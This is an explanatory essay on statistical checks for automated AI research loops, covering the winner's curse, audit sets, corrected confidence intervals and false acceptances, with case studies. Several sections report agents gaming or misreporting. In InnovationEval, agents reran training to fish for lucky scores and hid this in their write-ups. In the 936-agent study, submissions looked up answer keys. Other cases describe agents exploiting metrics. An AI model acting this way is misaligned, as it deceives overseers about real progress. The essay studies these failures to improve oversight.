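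ZayxShawn also argues that the correction is unnecessary because PACE already limits the error of each decision. That is reasonable if occasional useless changes are acceptable, but PACE doesn't limit how many accumulate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a shrinking error allowance for the whole run. But the paper leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent generates its own data, and its live software-engineering tests omitted this check to save time.

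Strict rules can also stop a loop while real improvements remain possible. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a rule that accepts a candidate only if it improves enough on tasks the incumbent failed and its performance on previously successful tasks changes by no more than a set amount. To set the required improvement, the rule counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss and adds an allowance for measurement error. If the permitted change is 2 points and the error allowance is 3, no candidate can replace an agent that already solves about 95% of its tasks, because the remaining failures leave too little room for a large enough gain. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise this ceiling, but confirming ever smaller gains can require ever more evaluation.

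## Estimating the real gain after the search

A loop can choose a good candidate and still misreport its gain over the starting system. For example, if the starting system scores below its true performance by chance, every candidate's measured gain rises by the same amount, so the ranking is unaffected but the reported gain is too high. A loop can also choose a poor candidate and measure its gain accurately.

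### What two prompt optimizers reported

Hu and Tang's measurements of the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 include examples of both problems. In the table, the reported gain is the final prompt's validation score minus the starting prompt's, and the real gain is the same difference on 600 audit items (both in percentage points).

| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
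|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

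On TREC, the larger validation set made GEPA's reported gain more accurate but did not help it select a better candidate. MIPROv2's reported gain was nearly the same with both sets, although its real gain was twice as large with 256 items.

Reported gains were especially misleading when the prompts had little room to improve. When GEPA started from prompts it had already optimized, its reported gain with 16 items was 25 points on both tasks, which is only four more correct answers. Candidates also tie with so few items. In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions shared the top score, and the optimizer kept the first, which was the starting instruction.

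Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's winner's-curse formula predicted. The formula treats the programs as independent draws, but GEPA builds new programs from ones that already did well on the same items. The formula is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gain on fresh data.

### Auditing the start and the finish

The simplest correction is to score the starting version and the final version once on an audit set. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs of their own loop with 16 selection items. The audit scored two instructions on 64 items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 the loop used to choose candidates.

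The table compares the audit with the loop's own report and with shrinkage, which reduces each accepted candidate's measured lead over the average candidate by a factor estimated from the loop's log. Each cell gives the average error and the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 / 15.5 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
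| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 / 10.7 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit, 16 items | 32 | 0.0 / 10.7 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit, 64 items | 128 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit, 128 items | 256 | −0.1 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the 64-item audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. An audit of this size can show that a reported 20-point gain is probably false, but it can't distinguish a gain of 3 points from a loss of 3.

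A small audit can be worse than no audit if the selection set is large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit. The audit was unbiased, but its extra noise outweighed the bias it removed.

Shrinkage requires no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias. But under greedy acceptance, its average error for individual combinations of model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It corrected too much on TREC, where the first accepted changes were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. The incumbent's accumulated luck on a reused set introduces an error shared by all candidates' measured gains, and shrinking those gains toward their own average can't remove it.

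The audit stays unbiased only if its result doesn't influence what gets reported. Suppose a researcher runs five searches that end with equally good systems, audits each on a separate set of 64 items and publishes the best result. If the audits have independent errors, each with a standard error of 5.7 points, the published gain will be 6.6 points too high on average. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher would need to audit the winner again on new items.

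The audit items also have to differ from the selection items in content. Hu and Tang split the two sets by item number and later found that 12 TREC questions in the audit set also appeared word for word in the pool used for selection and feedback. Removing them did not change the main conclusions, but a dataset with more duplicates could make an audit too favorable.

### Freezing the winners before an outer test

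In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar separation to check an agent's choices. The tasks were to predict ten properties of materials, such as stiffness or electrical behavior, from a chemical formula or a crystal structure. They ran seven searches of about 100 attempts each, 701 in total. Each search could change only one part of the prediction program: the input features, the model, the numerical representation of chemical elements or the training data.

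The agent saw only five-fold cross-validation scores from the training portion of the data. At the end of each search, the researchers froze the winning code. For each property, they used the same cross-validation scores to choose among the frozen winners and the unchanged program. They waited until after this choice to score all the options on an outer test set, which the agent had never seen.

The chosen option was also the best on the outer test for nine of the ten properties. If the cross-validation scores had carried no information, about 2.3 would have matched on average. The two sets of scores ranked 67 pairs of options in the same order and eight in the opposite order, with one tie.

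The exception was the energy needed to peel a single layer from a crystal. The chosen change had cut the cross-validation error from 42.85 to 38.79, but on the outer test the changed program's error was 26.11, higher than the unchanged program's 25.53. The outer test had only 128 cases, so chance may have distorted its result instead of the inner one.

This is good evidence that the searches led to sound choices, although each choice was among only four or five options, some of which differed greatly. For example, one change to the input features nearly halved the error on one property. The inner scores could still be badly wrong about small gains, so the nine matches don't show that these scores measured the gains accurately. One winning change to the representation reduced error by an average of 1.4% across six properties in cross-validation but increased it by 3.0% on the outer test.

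Ning and colleagues combined the winning features with the winning model for the six properties predicted from crystal structure. The combination reduced error by 26.3% on average, compared with 19.0% for the better of the two changes on each property. They chose the combination based on the outer results, so the same data no longer provided a fully independent test of it. The bias is probably small because they tried only one combination and did no further tuning.

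### Confidence intervals for a winner

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. It is valid for an audit because the audit data did not influence the choice. When researchers use the same data to choose a candidate and to measure it, the winner's curse makes the interval miss the true value too often, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains. With a hundred equally good candidates and independent errors, the interval would contain the winner's true value only 8% of the time.

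*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops confidence intervals that account for selecting the best result. Its main example is a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Only the San Jose site had a clear effect, raising earnings over two years by more than $6,500 per person. A later study tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 other sites and measured an effect of −$1,135.

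In simulations based on the trial, the estimate for the winning site exceeded its true effect nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. The winner's curse was therefore a plausible explanation for the failed replication.

*Conditional inference*, one of the corrected methods, accounts for the fact that the winner's score had to exceed the runner-up's. It lowers the winner's estimate more when the lead is smaller. For normal errors, the reduction is 0.03 standard errors for a lead of two standard errors, 0.3 for a lead of one, 1.1 for half, and 6.8 for a tenth. A near tie contains little information about how good the winner is, so the interval can become extremely wide.

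Because San Jose had a large lead, the correction changed its estimated effect by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues therefore concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the replication's failure. San Jose probably had advantages that the other sites lacked, such as close ties to local employers.

*Projection* is a simpler method that makes the interval wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once. The interval never becomes extremely wide, but it doesn't get narrower when one candidate has a clear lead. With 13 independent candidates it is 47% wider than the ordinary interval, and with 100 it is 77% wider.

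Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method as the default, which uses conditional inference but keeps the result inside a 99.5% projection interval. In a second example, they chose neighborhoods in 50 US metropolitan areas by how much children from poorer families later earned. Ordinary intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, hybrid intervals 3.58 and conditional intervals 21.46. The hybrid method lowered the estimated benefit of the chosen neighborhoods from 12.25 to 10.27 percentile points.

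They also tested a common form of shrinkage that assumes true effects are normally distributed. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and tended to do worst where the normal distribution fitted badly. Rare large improvements or catastrophic failures among a loop's candidates could cause similar errors.

These intervals can't correct the scores logged during an adaptive search. The calculations assume that each candidate's score is normally distributed around its true value, but an agent that has read earlier scores may write candidates that fit the selection set. A loop could instead freeze a few finalists, score them all on fresh items and compute a hybrid interval for the best one.

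### Repeated splitting

A researcher with one batch of fresh data can also choose the winner on one half and measure it on the other. This makes the estimate unbiased but leaves less data for the choice. In the job-training simulations, choosing on half the data lowered the average true effect of the selected site by $514, or more than a quarter.

Repeating the split and averaging the results makes better use of the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, built a method called SIREN on this idea, for reporting the results of prompt searches:

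1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate pool of items and randomly divide it in two.
3. Score the shortlist on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better scores.
4. Score the shortlist on the second half and compute the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
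6. Estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which recomputes the average many times with random changes in how much each item counts.

The bootstrap accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the measured scores. It resamples items instead of splits because the ten splits share the same items, so their agreement would make the result look too certain.

The guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, independent items that the search has not used, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Giving the top scorer all the weight breaks the last condition, because a tiny change in score can move all the weight to another candidate. In simulations with near ties, 95% intervals contained the target 89.8% of the time under that rule, compared with 93.7 to 96.0% with smooth weights.

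SIREN estimates the expected performance of a candidate drawn at random from the shortlist, using the weights as probabilities. With the published settings, two candidates that score 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist and may be well below the performance of the candidate a user would deploy.

This matters where SIREN changed a conclusion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on university-level mathematics and law questions. For one model, Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% in mathematics. After a search using 1.5 million tokens, the best candidate on the separate pool scored 21.4%, which suggests that tuning helped. SIREN's figure was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning slightly lowered the score.

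In 176 comparisons of this kind, SIREN agreed with its reference value about whether tuning had helped in 167, and the best candidate's score agreed in 109. But the reference value used SIREN's own weighting rule. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, both were right in 165 cases, and the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

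Most of the disagreement therefore came from the two methods measuring different things. A user who will deploy one prompt should audit that prompt. Repeated splitting is more useful for comparing search methods, where the result should not depend on which candidate happened to win. However, its weights need to match how people would use the shortlist.

### How many items a gain requires

The number of items needed to confirm a gain follows from the standard error of the measured difference, √(v/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), the true gain d must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting d = 2.80 · √(v/n) gives

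n = 7.85 · v / d²

With v = 0.1, a typical value in Hu and Tang's experiments, this gives the following sizes.

| True gain, in points | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 310 |
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 31,000 |
| 0.2 | 200,000 |

Detecting a gain one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many items, but small changes usually alter fewer answers, which reduces the number needed. If a change affects only 1% of answers, v is about 0.01 and detecting a 0.2-point gain takes about 20,000 items. Even if the change affects only 0.2% of answers and improves every one of them, the test still needs about 4,000 items to include enough of those answers.

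These figures don't include training noise, which adding test items can't reduce. If the score difference between two training runs has a standard deviation of 1 point from this noise alone, detecting a 0.2-point gain takes about 200 training runs of each system, even with an unlimited test set.

### Adding up many small gains

A mature research loop may make most of its progress in steps of a few tenths of a point. Adding up the gains recorded in its log can give a large total, most of which is not real.

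Companies that test new features on some of their users have the same problem. They launch the features that show a significant benefit and add up the measured effects. According to the summary in *MUSE* (2025), *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) describes how totals that include only significant experiments can overstate the overall effect, and proposes estimators that correct for this.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate if each experiment uses fresh data. Suppose a change has true effect a and measurement error with standard deviation e, and the company keeps it if the measured effect exceeds a threshold t. Its error enters the total only when the change passes, so on average each tested change adds a false gain of

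e · φ((t − a) / e)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a hundred useless changes with e = 0.5 points, greedy acceptance (t = 0) adds about 20 points of false gains to the log. Requiring significance at the one-sided 5% level reduces this to about 5 points, all from about five accepted changes.

To correct the total, an analyst must sum this expression over every tested change, including the rejected ones. The true effects are unknown, and substituting the measured effects gives only a rough correction. In the two examples, this rough correction would subtract about 14 points instead of 20, and 7 instead of 5. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, recommends a Bayesian estimate, which avoids the bias if the assumed distribution of true effects is correct.

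The calculation doesn't apply to a loop that reuses its selection items and stored scores. In such a loop, each recorded gain is the new incumbent's score minus the old one's on the same items, so the gains add up to the final score minus the starting score. This total overstates the real gain by the increase in the incumbent's inflation between the start and end of the search.

In either kind of loop, the total gain is much easier to confirm than the gain from each change. Twenty real gains of 0.2 points add up to 4 points, and with v = 0.1 an audit comparing the first and last versions needs only about 500 items to detect that total. These two versions will probably differ on more answers than versions separated by a single change, but even with v = 0.2 about 1,000 items are enough. Confirming each change separately would take 200,000 items per change.

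The audit can't show which changes produced the total. Fifteen gains of 0.4 points and five losses of 0.4 also add up to 4 points. Removing half of the changes and auditing again can narrow this down, since ten changes worth 2 points together can be tested with about 2,000 items. The number of items needed rises quickly as the groups get smaller, so a loop that works in small steps can have a well-confirmed total gain while most of its individual changes remain unproven.

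## What would let statistical checks replace human review

### Six conditions

A research loop could run without human review if nearly every change that passed its tests made real progress toward the research goal. This would require six conditions to hold, some of which a program can check more fully than others.

1. The metric tracks the goal. To confirm this, someone has to measure a range of candidates on both. A program can calculate how well the two rankings agree, but a person has to decide what the goal is and how to measure it. The agreement can also break down later, when the search reaches candidates unlike the ones in the comparison.
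2. The agent can't influence its own score. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a server scores candidates in isolation from the sandbox where the agent works. A program can test this kind of barrier and confirm that nobody has altered the scoring code. It can't prove that the scoring code is free of flaws that a candidate could exploit.
3. The loop has enough unused data for the gains it seeks. Once someone has chosen the smallest gain worth having, the number of items follows from arithmetic, and a program can remove duplicates. Whether the items resemble the cases that matter is a judgment.
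4. The agent receives limited feedback. The scoring software can enforce the limit and count the answers it has given.
5. Nobody changes the acceptance rule during the run. A dated copy of the rule, saved before the first experiment, is enough to check this.
6. The designer knows how many useless changes the whole run is likely to accept. A loop can measure this by mixing in dummy candidates, such as the unchanged incumbent with a new seed, and counting how many pass. Dummies reveal only errors due to luck, however. A candidate that exploits a flaw in the metric can pass every time.

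### False acceptances over a whole run

An error rate that is reasonable for one test can be far too high for a long run of tests. Suppose a loop tests 10,000 candidates, of which 500 (5%) help and 9,500 do nothing. With a 5% error rate per test and 80% power, it accepts 400 of the helpful changes and 475 of the useless ones, so more than half of the 875 accepted changes are useless. With an error rate of 0.1% and 60% power, it accepts 300 helpful changes and about 10 useless ones, so only about 3% of the 310 are useless.

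The share of accepted changes that are false depends on how many candidates help, which can change during a run. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the first accepted change produced about four fifths of a 27-point gain in accuracy. A later phase tested many ideas, but few succeeded and gains were near zero. If only 1% of the 10,000 candidates helped, 86% of accepted changes would be false under the looser rule and 14% under the stricter one.

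The stricter rule requires more computing. In a one-sided test with normal errors, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the power from 80% to 27% if the amount of data per candidate stayed the same. Raising the power to 60% would take 1.8 times as much data per candidate.

Testing in two stages requires much less testing overall. The loop can first test all 10,000 candidates at the 5% level, then retest the 875 that pass on fresh data, with a 2% false-positive rate and 75% power. This yields the same 300 real changes and 10 false ones, and the second stage adds only about a tenth to the amount of testing in the first.

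False acceptances do more damage when later work builds on them. Suppose an experiment makes sense only if ten earlier findings are all real. The chance that all ten are real is about 0.04% if the loop accepted them under the looser rule, compared with 73% under the stricter rule. A useless change to a program may do no direct harm, but an agent that reads in the log that the change helped may run many experiments trying to refine it. If this makes later proposals less likely to help, the share of false acceptances rises further.

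### The precedent in human genetics

Genetics once had a similar problem. Until the mid-2000s, researchers looking for inherited causes of common diseases usually picked a few genes that seemed biologically plausible and tested them in small samples. Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002) reviewed 166 reported associations studied at least three times and found that only six had replicated consistently. Border and colleagues (2019) later tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

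*Genome-wide association studies* test DNA variants across the whole genome, so researchers no longer need to guess which genes matter. Researchers treat testing the common variants as equivalent to about a million independent tests. Dividing a total error allowance of 5% by a million gives the field's standard threshold, a p-value below 0.00000005. Researchers also came to expect confirmation in a new sample of people. Detecting an effect of a given size at the strict threshold takes only about five times as many people as at the ordinary 5% level.

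Several features of genetics made this possible. The list of variants existed before anyone collected the data, so researchers could set the significance threshold from its length. A person's inherited DNA doesn't change in response to earlier results. The outcome was usually the disease itself, or at least a diagnosis of it. And when researchers needed a fresh sample, they could recruit more people or combine their data with other groups'.

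In genetics, statistical thresholds haven't replaced human judgment. A 2010 study in *Science* reported genetic signatures of extreme old age, but it was retracted the following year because of errors in a genotyping chip and inadequate quality control. A false association caused by systematic measurement error can pass any statistical threshold. Researchers also need biological experiments to identify which gene a variant affects.

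An automated research loop lacks most of these features. It has no complete list of possible changes, and an agent writes new ones after reading earlier scores. A candidate can interfere with the program that scores it, and its effect may depend on which other changes the incumbent already contains. The metric is often a proxy. New text is plentiful, but fresh data is scarce for some tasks, such as competition mathematics.

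Scoring a frozen list of finalists once on fresh data recreates part of the genetic design, because the number of tests is then known and the agent can't adapt to the results.

### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI. Two agents, running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their gains over a strong baseline with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

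On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than this because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to find the problem and exclude the gains from the reruns.

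A program could have handled this fault by retraining each final method with several new seeds. The faults in the write-ups are harder for a program to catch. Both agents described at length mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work they had used.

The human paper was probably in the training data of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method without attribution. Copying was a fault here because Epoch wanted to measure invention. A company that only wanted a better model might be happy with the copy, so whether the score counts as a success depends on the goal.

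### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment by the preprint platform alphaXiv and many universities, published in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

Checks that used the code and data worked well. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

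The agents also founded a journal. Its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that in each one the code didn't match the claims. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned the other agents, one of them found leaked benchmark answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

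Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections barely helped distinguish sound drafts from faulty ones. Their criticisms were more valuable as ideas for tests. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones in 24 of 120.

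Adding more referees may not help if they make the same mistakes. Three referees who each miss 30% of flaws will all miss only 2.7% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they share the same blind spots. The study found shared blind spots among agents from the same model families, and about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

Correct numbers also led to wrong conclusions. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Software could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring a confidence interval and a stated smallest effect of interest. Catching other mistakes requires knowing how the experiment worked. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a server's rate limits as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

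The study also compared 202 agent papers with similar human ones and found the agents' papers more rigorous. This result is less reliable than the audit findings because the judges were two language models that read only the text, and because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication process.

### Amazon's book recommendations

The same problems arise in production loops, where experiments are more expensive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks of applying Karpathy's method to Amazon's book recommendations. Two loops ran more than 220 experiments. In both, the agents could read the evaluator's output but not change its code.

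The first loop represented each book as a list of numbers, so that similar books would be close together. Its metric, Recall@6, measured how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. The second loop sorted books into nested groups, and its main metric, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books within a group were.

The automatic checks mainly saved computing time. In the first loop, a second agent reviewed and rewrote each training script before it ran. On its first use it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than ten hours. A third agent suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled.

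The second loop relied more on people. In one run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator timed out, and the loop continued until a human intervened. A simple limit on repeated failures could have stopped it sooner.

A problem with the metric was harder to fix. The agent found that creating more and smaller groups raised coherence, even though many of the deeper groups contained a single book. Protecting the evaluator did not prevent this, because the agent raised coherence without altering the evaluator. The researchers restricted the structure of the groups and added another measure of how usable they were. None of the 15 runs then met all three targets. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a separate processing step outside the model.

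The main reported result also shows the effect of selection. Recall@6 rose from 3.79% with the hand-tuned system to 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high. The 6.90% came from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result, so about 23% of the headline gain came from using the best date. Chandran and colleagues report both figures, although their abstract gives only the higher one. They had not yet tested whether either loop's metric predicted customer behavior.

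The hand-tuned system covered only about 17% of the catalog. While working on an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this and, without being asked, added a way to place the remaining books using their text. This was one of its most useful contributions, but selecting changes by Recall@6 alone would have given no reason to keep it.

### Meta's search suggestions

At Meta, people left more of the individual decisions to the score. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a 31-day automated search for a better model to rank search suggestions. The search tested 1,097 candidates, accepted 325 and used about 360,000 GPU-hours. No one had to approve each change, but engineers occasionally redirected the search and reviewed the final model.

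Each round trained about seven candidates alongside a *variance probe*, apparently an unchanged copy of the current model. A candidate passed if its prediction error was at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's. The engineers based this threshold on the average difference between earlier probe runs. If "average difference" means the average absolute difference, and the noise is normally distributed, a change with no effect has a 21% chance of passing. About 230 of the 1,097 candidates would then have passed even if none had any effect.

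The final results are consistent with many false acceptances. The ten largest contributions to the final model add up to 0.0227, slightly more than its total improvement of 0.0224, so the other changes gained nothing overall. In one case, the agent removed a change only after 18 later experiments showed that it had made the model worse. Li and colleagues say the 325 acceptances should be read as search decisions.

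For an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.0019, which only seven of the ten largest contributions reached. Another option would be to retrain every accepted candidate once, which, at an average of four hours on 64 GPUs, would take about 84,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of what the search used.

The final model did pass an independent test, an online experiment lasting more than a week in which it increased the number of searches by 0.23% (95% interval 0.08 to 0.38%). This result supports the combined change, but it doesn't show whether each part helped.

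People still had to correct the metric. An earlier version of the loop optimized a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. That measure gave too much weight to easy predictions, such as when a user wanted one particular destination, and improvements on it did not reliably carry over to real use. The engineers replaced it with a weighted combination of two measures, chosen because they had matched online results in earlier experiments. Even then, the new model made the page appear more slowly, which the offline metric did not measure.

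### The case for removing review

Human review can't keep up with loops of this size. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five fields within weeks, and the researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. If a person has to review every result, running experiments faster will mostly add to the backlog.

On a well-specified task, a program can also check work more reliably than a human reviewer can. A proof checker tests every step of a proof, however long it is. *Infinity Machine* (2026) tries to make checks this reliable on tasks where an agent writes the evaluator. The system tests the evaluator on cases with known answers. An adversarial audit then looks for ways to cheat it, and the system replays any exploits to confirm that they work. Finally, an agent that has never seen the evaluator checks the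 result.

The paper reports results on 14 problems, including four advances on open problems in quantum information, and every claim was checked by a verifier that the agent did not write. This is good evidence that some research can proceed without a person approving each evaluator. The evidence applies best to problems where a correct answer is easy to recognize. The calibration step needs cases whose answers are already known, and an audit can miss an exploit that nobody thinks to try.

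Many tasks would need only occasional review. A person could approve the metric and evaluator before the run, then examine the final system. Meta's loop already works roughly this way. Reviewers would probably have learned less from reading all 325 accepted changes than from the online experiment.

### Choosing and revising the metric

Even a perfect checker can test only the statement it receives. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) notes a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication and the version a computer had checked. The software can establish that the formal version is true, but someone still has to compare it with the intended theorem.

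Repeating a measurement makes it more precise but doesn't reveal whether a gain came from exploiting the rules. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, an agent tried to reduce the time needed to train an image classifier. A new technique produced a real improvement, from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, but other apparent savings came from exploiting the rules. Researchers timed the solution precisely by running it 200 times, yet they still needed an audit and substantial human regrading to separate the real savings from the false ones.

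Such exploits may be more common than new ideas, at least on some tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions that agents produced for AI research problems. Sixteen exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, while only three still counted as novel after manual review. Ranking solutions by score alone can't distinguish these two groups.

Agents can find many of these faults when asked to review work, but they don't always act on what they find. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents' final blind reviews broadly agreed with human experts about many of the papers' limitations. Yet when outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the one that recommended acceptance. Choosing the most favorable of several reviews also creates a winner's curse. A separate program could prevent this by combining the reviews under a rule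 the agent can't change.

It is less clear whether agents could also revise the metric. An agent that can change its own metric may choose one that makes its candidates look good, so the revision has to be checked against something else. That could be a more trusted measurement, such as an online experiment, and a program could regularly adjust the metric's weights to predict the experiment's results. Meta's engineers did something similar by hand. But an online experiment measures several outcomes, and someone has to decide how to trade them off. Meta accepted a slower page in return for more searches, and more data would not have shown how much delay an extra search is worth.
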